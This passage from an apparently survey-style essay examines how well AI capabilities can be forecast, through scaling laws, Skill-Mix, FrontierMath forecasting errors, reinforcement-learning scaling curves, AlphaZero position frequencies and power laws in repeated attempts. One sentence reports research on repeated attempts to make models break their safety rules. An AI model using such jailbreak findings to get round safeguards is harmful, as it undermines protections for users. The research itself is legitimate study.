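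However, when the proof joins two passages, the skills in a pair can come from different passages. This is a weakness because answering a question about irony in one passage and a question about physics in the next is easier than using both skills in one sentence. The assumption that mistakes track excess loss would also need checking, and nobody can measure excess loss from text alone, because that requires knowing the loss floor.

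The theory inspired *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), a direct test of whether models can combine skills. It uses 101 language skills and 100 topics that are uncommon in ordinary text. Each question asks a model to use several randomly chosen skills in a few sentences on one topic. For example, a model might have to write two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a logical deduction and an irrelevant distraction. There are about 79 million ways to choose five of the 101 skills, and nearly 8 billion once the topics are included, so memorised answers are of little use.

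Most models that Yu and colleagues tested struggled to combine three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. The researchers estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills used a combination of skills and topic that was not in its training text. In general, larger models could combine more skills, as the theory predicts.

The results do not test the predicted rate of growth. Going from two skills to five should take about 20 times the parameters and 20 times the text, but OpenAI has not published either number for GPT-4. The models also differed in their training methods, and some that ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, Meta's 70-billion-parameter chatbot, on a popular leaderboard did worse on this test. The theory gives only a minimum rate of growth, so faster growth would not contradict it.

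Even if the rate is right, the theory can't predict which capability will appear next. It applies to most combinations of skills, and the one a developer cares about may be an exception. Arora and Goyal expect combinations of common skills to come first, but a forecaster would again need the frequencies to use this. Their theory also can't predict how fast the loss on a particular kind of text, such as mathematics or code, falls as the average loss falls.

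### Forecasting from existing models

Developers can avoid these unknowns by extrapolating from existing models, most simply by plotting small models' task scores against loss and extending the curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or jumped.

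That 39% is the share of tasks with regular trends, not the accuracy of forecasts. Some irregular trends result from how the measurements were made. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that set up the test differently. On a reading test called BoolQ, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Measuring loss on different text can even reverse which of two training collections seems better. A forecaster therefore has to check that a trend is regular for the exact test and training data being used.

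Tuning small models carefully removes part of the problem. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but obtained an accurate one with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so tuning them poorly makes the scaling law unreliable.

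But this work concerns loss, and the team warns that small errors grow with extrapolation. To connect loss with capability, they rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they reach the same loss. A developer can therefore compare two designs by their losses alone, but cannot tell from this what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached.

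Public models are a cheaper source of data. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) predicts performance from existing models' scores on standard benchmarks instead of from training compute. Its predictions were recorded before some of the models used to check them were released, which is a stronger test than fitting old scores. But if every public model performs at chance on a task, forecasters can't extrapolate from the scores on that task.

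Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, can provide a signal in this situation. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning makes a jump appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in weaker models still. They fine-tuned partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA models on different numbers of examples and recorded the loss at which scores began to rise. They then extended the relation between the number of examples and this loss down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to forecast when models will succeed without fine-tuning.

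On four tests, the forecasts came within 0.1 of the loss at which the jump occurred. In some cases the method worked using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the jump. An error of 0.1 is as large as the difference in loss between the models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters in the earlier example. Larger models had already passed all four jumps, so Snell and colleagues knew that the jumps existed. A developer who uses the method on a new task needs training examples for it and small models that succeed at it after fine-tuning.

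The most precise forecasts come from examining a model's internals during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and monitored them for attention heads that attend to the preceding token. These heads form before induction heads, which copy earlier patterns. The time they formed predicted when each model would learn to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. This method can predict differences between models trained on the same text.

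The early heads can also give false alarms. Howe designed an artificial language in which looking at the preceding token is useful for reasons other than copying, and prevented ten models from learning to copy. The early heads still formed in all ten. A rule that combined this signal with more of the known mechanism gave no false alarms. However, researchers knew how copying works before they looked for its precursor, and they have no comparable account of how a large model solves a research problem.

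### The record on FrontierMath

Forecasters have recently made much larger errors than those in these experiments. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. One was Todd's own August 2025 estimate that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

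Most forecasters had expected even slower progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above average, but models reached 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly.

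All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the whole rise on FrontierMath. If every problem takes the same number of independent steps, going from 40% to 94% requires the loss per step to fall by a factor of about 15, regardless of the number of steps. With a parameter exponent of 0.35, this would take about 2,000 times as many parameters, far more than developers could have added in nine months. The calculation is crude because some problems are much harder than others, but it suggests that someone who accounted for the scoring and predicted the exponent perfectly would also have expected much slower progress.

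The other theories would not have helped much more. To use the quanta model, a forecaster would have needed to know which methods the problems require and how often training text teaches them. Arora and Goyal's theory would have required knowing how many skills a typical problem involves, and its guarantee covers only text like the training text. No published data statistic indicated when scores would reach 94%, or even 40%.

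These theories also cover only one of the four sources Todd credits for the progress, training on text. The other three are reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), more computation while answering, and software that lets models act as agents. These could have raised the score during 2026 even if the statistics of web text had stayed exactly the same.

A simple extrapolation of recent scores might have done better. Progress had sped up after 2024, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. Todd had also underestimated how quickly low scores can climb. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Correcting these mistakes required no information about the training data. Todd had corrected both by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate.

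## When the system generates its own data or makes many attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task and rewards the attempts that succeed. The training data don't exist until the model produces them, and they change as the model improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to expect different scaling laws from those of models trained on fixed data. It also means forecasters have no finished dataset whose statistics they could use to predict the result.

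Even when the set of practice problems is fixed, how much a language model learns from each problem can depend on how often it already solves that problem. Many training methods let the model try each problem several times and reinforce the answers that did better than the others. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time almost always gives a mixture of right and wrong answers. A problem that it solves 1% or 99% of the time gives a mixture in only about 15% of cases.

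Which problems are useful therefore depends on the model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) examines 15,470 problems that OpenAI's GPT-5-nano failed at least once. It groups them by whether a model solves them never, sometimes or always, and 32.3% changed groups when the model was switched to gpt-oss-120b.

### Board positions and Zipf's law

Board games are a more promising case for prediction, because the rules limit what data a player can generate. AlphaZero learns such games only by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate who is winning. Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers, and counted how often each board position occurred (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*). A position's frequency fell roughly as a power of its frequency rank, with exponents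 between 0.75 and 1.05. The exponents differed more between games than between agents playing the same game.

Most of this pattern comes from the way games branch. Suppose every position allows seven moves, players choose among them at random, and different moves never lead to the same position. After one move there are 7 possible positions, each occurring in 1/7 of games, and after two moves there are 49, each occurring in 1/49. A position $m$ moves into the game has a rank of about $7^m$ and a frequency of $7^{-m}$, so frequency is roughly proportional to one over rank. The exact curve is a staircase because all positions at the same depth are equally common. Neumann and Gros found that real rules smooth out the steps even when the moves are random, and that the choices of trained agents smooth them further.

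A forecaster could therefore estimate the Zipf exponent from random games before training anything. But the quanta model, in which a model learns the most common skills first, gives no useful prediction from this number, because its parameter exponent is the Zipf exponent minus one, which would be between $-0.25$ and 0.05 for these games. AlphaZero's scaling law also describes playing strength instead of loss. A player with twice its opponent's strength wins two games out of three, and strength grows as a power of the number of parameters. No theory yet derives that power from the frequencies of positions.

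Neumann and Gros looked for a connection by changing the agents' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose moves. If the search tries one move 200 times and another 100 times, an agent picks the first with a probability of 2/3 at a temperature of 1 and 16/17 at a temperature of 0.25. Lowering the temperature made the rare positions in Connect Four follow a steeper power law, and the scaling exponent for playing strength also changed. The agents' chance of choosing the best move stayed the same over the range of temperatures compared, so Neumann and Gros concluded that the change in positions caused the change in the exponent.

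This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it comes from test games played after the agents had finished training, so it does not show that the frequencies in the training data determine how fast larger agents improve. The relation was also not the straight line that the quanta model predicts. At the lowest temperatures, a few popular lines of play made up 75% to 90% of all positions visited, so it is unclear how much the rare positions mattered.

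The order of learning fits the quanta model better. The agents' estimates of who was winning were less accurate for rarer positions. This is surprising in Connect Four, where the common positions come early in the game and are the hardest to evaluate by exact calculation, so frequency seems to have mattered more than difficulty. However, the error rose smoothly with rank instead of jumping at the point where an agent ran out of capacity. Neumann and Gros suggest that this is because positions are not separate skills, and learning to evaluate one position partly helps a network evaluate similar ones.

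### When larger agents play worse

In Oware and Checkers, playing strength rose with agent size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with other settings became stronger than these, so the larger agents had not simply reached perfect play.

Both games remove pieces from the board, so games that began very differently often end in the same nearly empty positions, which are therefore among the most common. In Oware, these endings make up more than 80% of positions from about frequency rank 164 onward. Larger agents evaluated the endings more accurately than smaller agents did, but the openings less accurately. The loss matters more than the gain, because a search can solve most endings without the network.

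The largest Oware agent at first improved on openings and then got worse at them. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that this happened because the correct values of openings changed during training. An opening's value depends on how well both players continue, so it shifts as they improve, while the value of a position near the end hardly changes. The network may then keep what it learned about endings and lose what it learned about openings. Removing late turns from the training data does not solve the problem.

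Someone could play random games to check whether a game's endings recur often, and treat frequent recurrence as a warning that scaling may fail. But the evidence comes from four games, two with the problem and two without it, and the unusual frequencies are hard to see in the Checkers data.

Zheng and colleagues found a related effect in Craftax, a video game in which an agent fights enemies and explores dungeons. The smaller of two models overtook the larger one at $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations of training compute and fell behind again at $10^{15}$. Around that point, the agents stopped fighting and learned to enter the dungeon instead. They could reuse the capacity that fighting had taken up, so a larger network didn't help, and the smaller one could play more games with the same compute.

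The overall trend was still predictable. Zheng and colleagues rated agents by having them compete for the higher score on the same levels. A line fitted to these ratings predicted the expected share of wins at 100 times more compute with an error of about 11 percentage points. The raw scores were much harder to extrapolate. Because of the exchange of skills in Craftax, Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law applies to every task.

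### The curve for language models

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on reinforcement learning, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on problems held out from training. For a fixed model and fixed training problems, it followed

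$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ controls how steeply it improves. With $B = 2$, close to the value for their best method, a model makes 80% of the possible gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times. Far beyond the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as $C^{-B}$. The ceiling therefore plays the same role as the loss floor in the scaling laws for text.

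In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the pass rate at 100,000. This extrapolated by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 300 in Marin's forecast of pretraining loss.

Ceilings are hard to estimate from shorter runs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a curve that has a ceiling with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has none. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. When they trained for 150 more steps, a model that practised only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one that also practised programming levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

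### Whether the data predict the ceiling or the speed

Several of the choices that moved the ceiling had nothing to do with the data. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger models and longer answers also raised it. One change to the data, dropping problems once the model solved at least 90% of its attempts at them, raised it too. But Khatri and colleagues did not relate the ceiling to any measured property of the problems, and they left scaling laws for the training data to future work. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists the data and the quality of the answer checker among the things that can move the ceiling, but it gives no formula.

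The best evidence that a property of tasks can predict how quickly models learn them comes from artificial logic puzzles. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide which of several statements follows from a list of facts and rules, varying the depth of the proof and the kinds of rule. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of depth. The exponent was 1.05 when the puzzles used only "if–then" rules, and it rose with each addition of "and", "not", "or" and "for all", reaching 2.60. Doubling the depth therefore takes about twice as much training for the simplest logic and about six times as much for the richest.

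Someone could use such a curve to forecast the training needed for deeper proofs from the training needed for shallower ones. But Wang and colleagues obtained the exponents by training models, and nobody has calculated them from the rules of the logic. It is also unclear how to measure the depth or richness of ordinary mathematics problems.

A theory in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) suggests measuring how widely the training problems vary in difficulty. According to the theory, progress is smooth when each level is only moderately harder than the last, because solving one level prepares the model for the next. Large gaps between levels make progress stall and then jump. Applying this to real problems requires reliable measures of difficulty, but *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) finds that difficulty labels are unstable, and that performance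 on problems labelled unlearnable still improved at about a third of the normal rate.

Another possibility is to predict the results of reinforcement learning from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this by training models to predict the moves in human chess games and then using reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models trained on more games also improved faster. A one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

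If a statistic of fixed text predicts the pretraining loss, it may also help predict which model will do better after the same reinforcement learning. A forecaster would still have to run reinforcement learning on some models to measure how later performance depends on the loss. That relation also held only while the puzzles were hard enough to leave room for improvement.

### The power law in repeated attempts

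A model can also solve more problems without further training if it makes many attempts and there is a way to recognise a correct one. If each attempt independently has a chance $p$ of solving a problem, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$. This falls exponentially as $k$ grows, and is approximately $e^{-pk}$ when $p$ is small. If $p$ is 1%, the model has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row and a 0.004% chance of failing 1,000 times.

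Yet experiments on whole sets of problems had found a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both results can be true if the set contains enough problems with very low success rates. Let $f(p)$ describe how success rates are spread over the problems, and suppose that it behaves like $c\,p^{b-1}$ near zero. After many attempts, nearly all the unsolved problems have a low $p$, so their share is

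$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \approx c\int_0^\infty p^{b-1}e^{-pk}\,dp = c\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a number that depends only on $b$. After $k$ attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with success rates above $1/k$, and the share of problems below that rate falls as $k^{-b}$. The argument is the same as in Hutter's theory of a learner that memorises each item it sees, with attempts in place of training examples.

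If $f(p)$ is exactly $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$, so that $b = 0.3$, about 23% of problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts and about 6% after 10,000. Halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the number of attempts implies this pattern of low success rates.

In a test of the theory with Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate fell exponentially with repeated attempts on each problem and as a power law on average across problems. The power-law exponents estimated from the success rates agreed with those measured from repeated attempts. In separate experiments on getting models to break their safety rules, one model did not follow the power law. The theory explains this exception, because that model had no group of prompts with extremely low success rates.

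This is one of the clearest cases in which a measured distribution predicts a scaling exponent. Part of the agreement is guaranteed, though, because when attempts are independent, the success rates determine the whole curve. The shape of the distribution is uncertain at success rates too low to measure. With 100 attempts per problem, a success rate of one in a thousand usually looks the same as zero. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the problems whose success rates were too low to measure and fitted a smooth distribution that matched this count. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with extending the curve directly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to predict the success rate itself at large numbers of attempts.

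If the model has no chance of solving some problems, the curve will level off at the share of those problems, and a small sample cannot distinguish them from very hard ones. The distribution is also specific to one model and one set of problems, so it isn't a statistic of the training data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that the curve for a set of programming problems gets steeper with more training.

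Reinforcement learning also changes the distribution of success rates. If it multiplied every low success rate by 10, the exponent $b$ would stay the same and the model would need a tenth as many attempts. In practice, the changes are uneven. Cheng and colleagues often found, especially in mathematics, that reinforcement learning raised success on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. A distribution measured before reinforcement learning therefore can't predict the curve afterwards on its own.

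### How much recent progress came from these methods

Models with nearly the same pretraining loss can have very different abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about equal. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the 22-point gain, and related changes for the rest. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

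Very roughly half of recent progress came from outside pretraining, according to two estimates. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared publicly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, which is another way of expressing the pretraining loss. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. The second estimate is based on Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which found that the best scores rose 90% faster after April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If these methods caused all of the speed-up, they account for 47% of the progress since then.

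Both estimates use Epoch AI's capability index, so they are not independent. Neither separates reinforcement learning from longer reasoning or repeated attempts, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. The share may be higher in mathematics and programming, where computers can check many answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

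The improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss also accelerated remarkably over the past year or so, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Reinforcement learning therefore shouldn't get all the credit for the gains that forecasters failed to expect in 2026, including the rise in FrontierMath scores.

These results mean that a forecast based on a fixed collection of text would miss a large part of the progress even if it predicted the loss perfectly. The missing part depends on which problems a model can already solve occasionally. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts looks impossible on an ordinary test, but the model will probably solve it if it makes several thousand attempts, and reinforcement learning can then make the successful method more common. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments,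 reinforcement learning on hard puzzles sometimes strengthened correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened wrong ones. Measuring very low success rates might therefore give an earlier warning of a capability jump than the usual test scores, but it would not show which rare successes training will strengthen.
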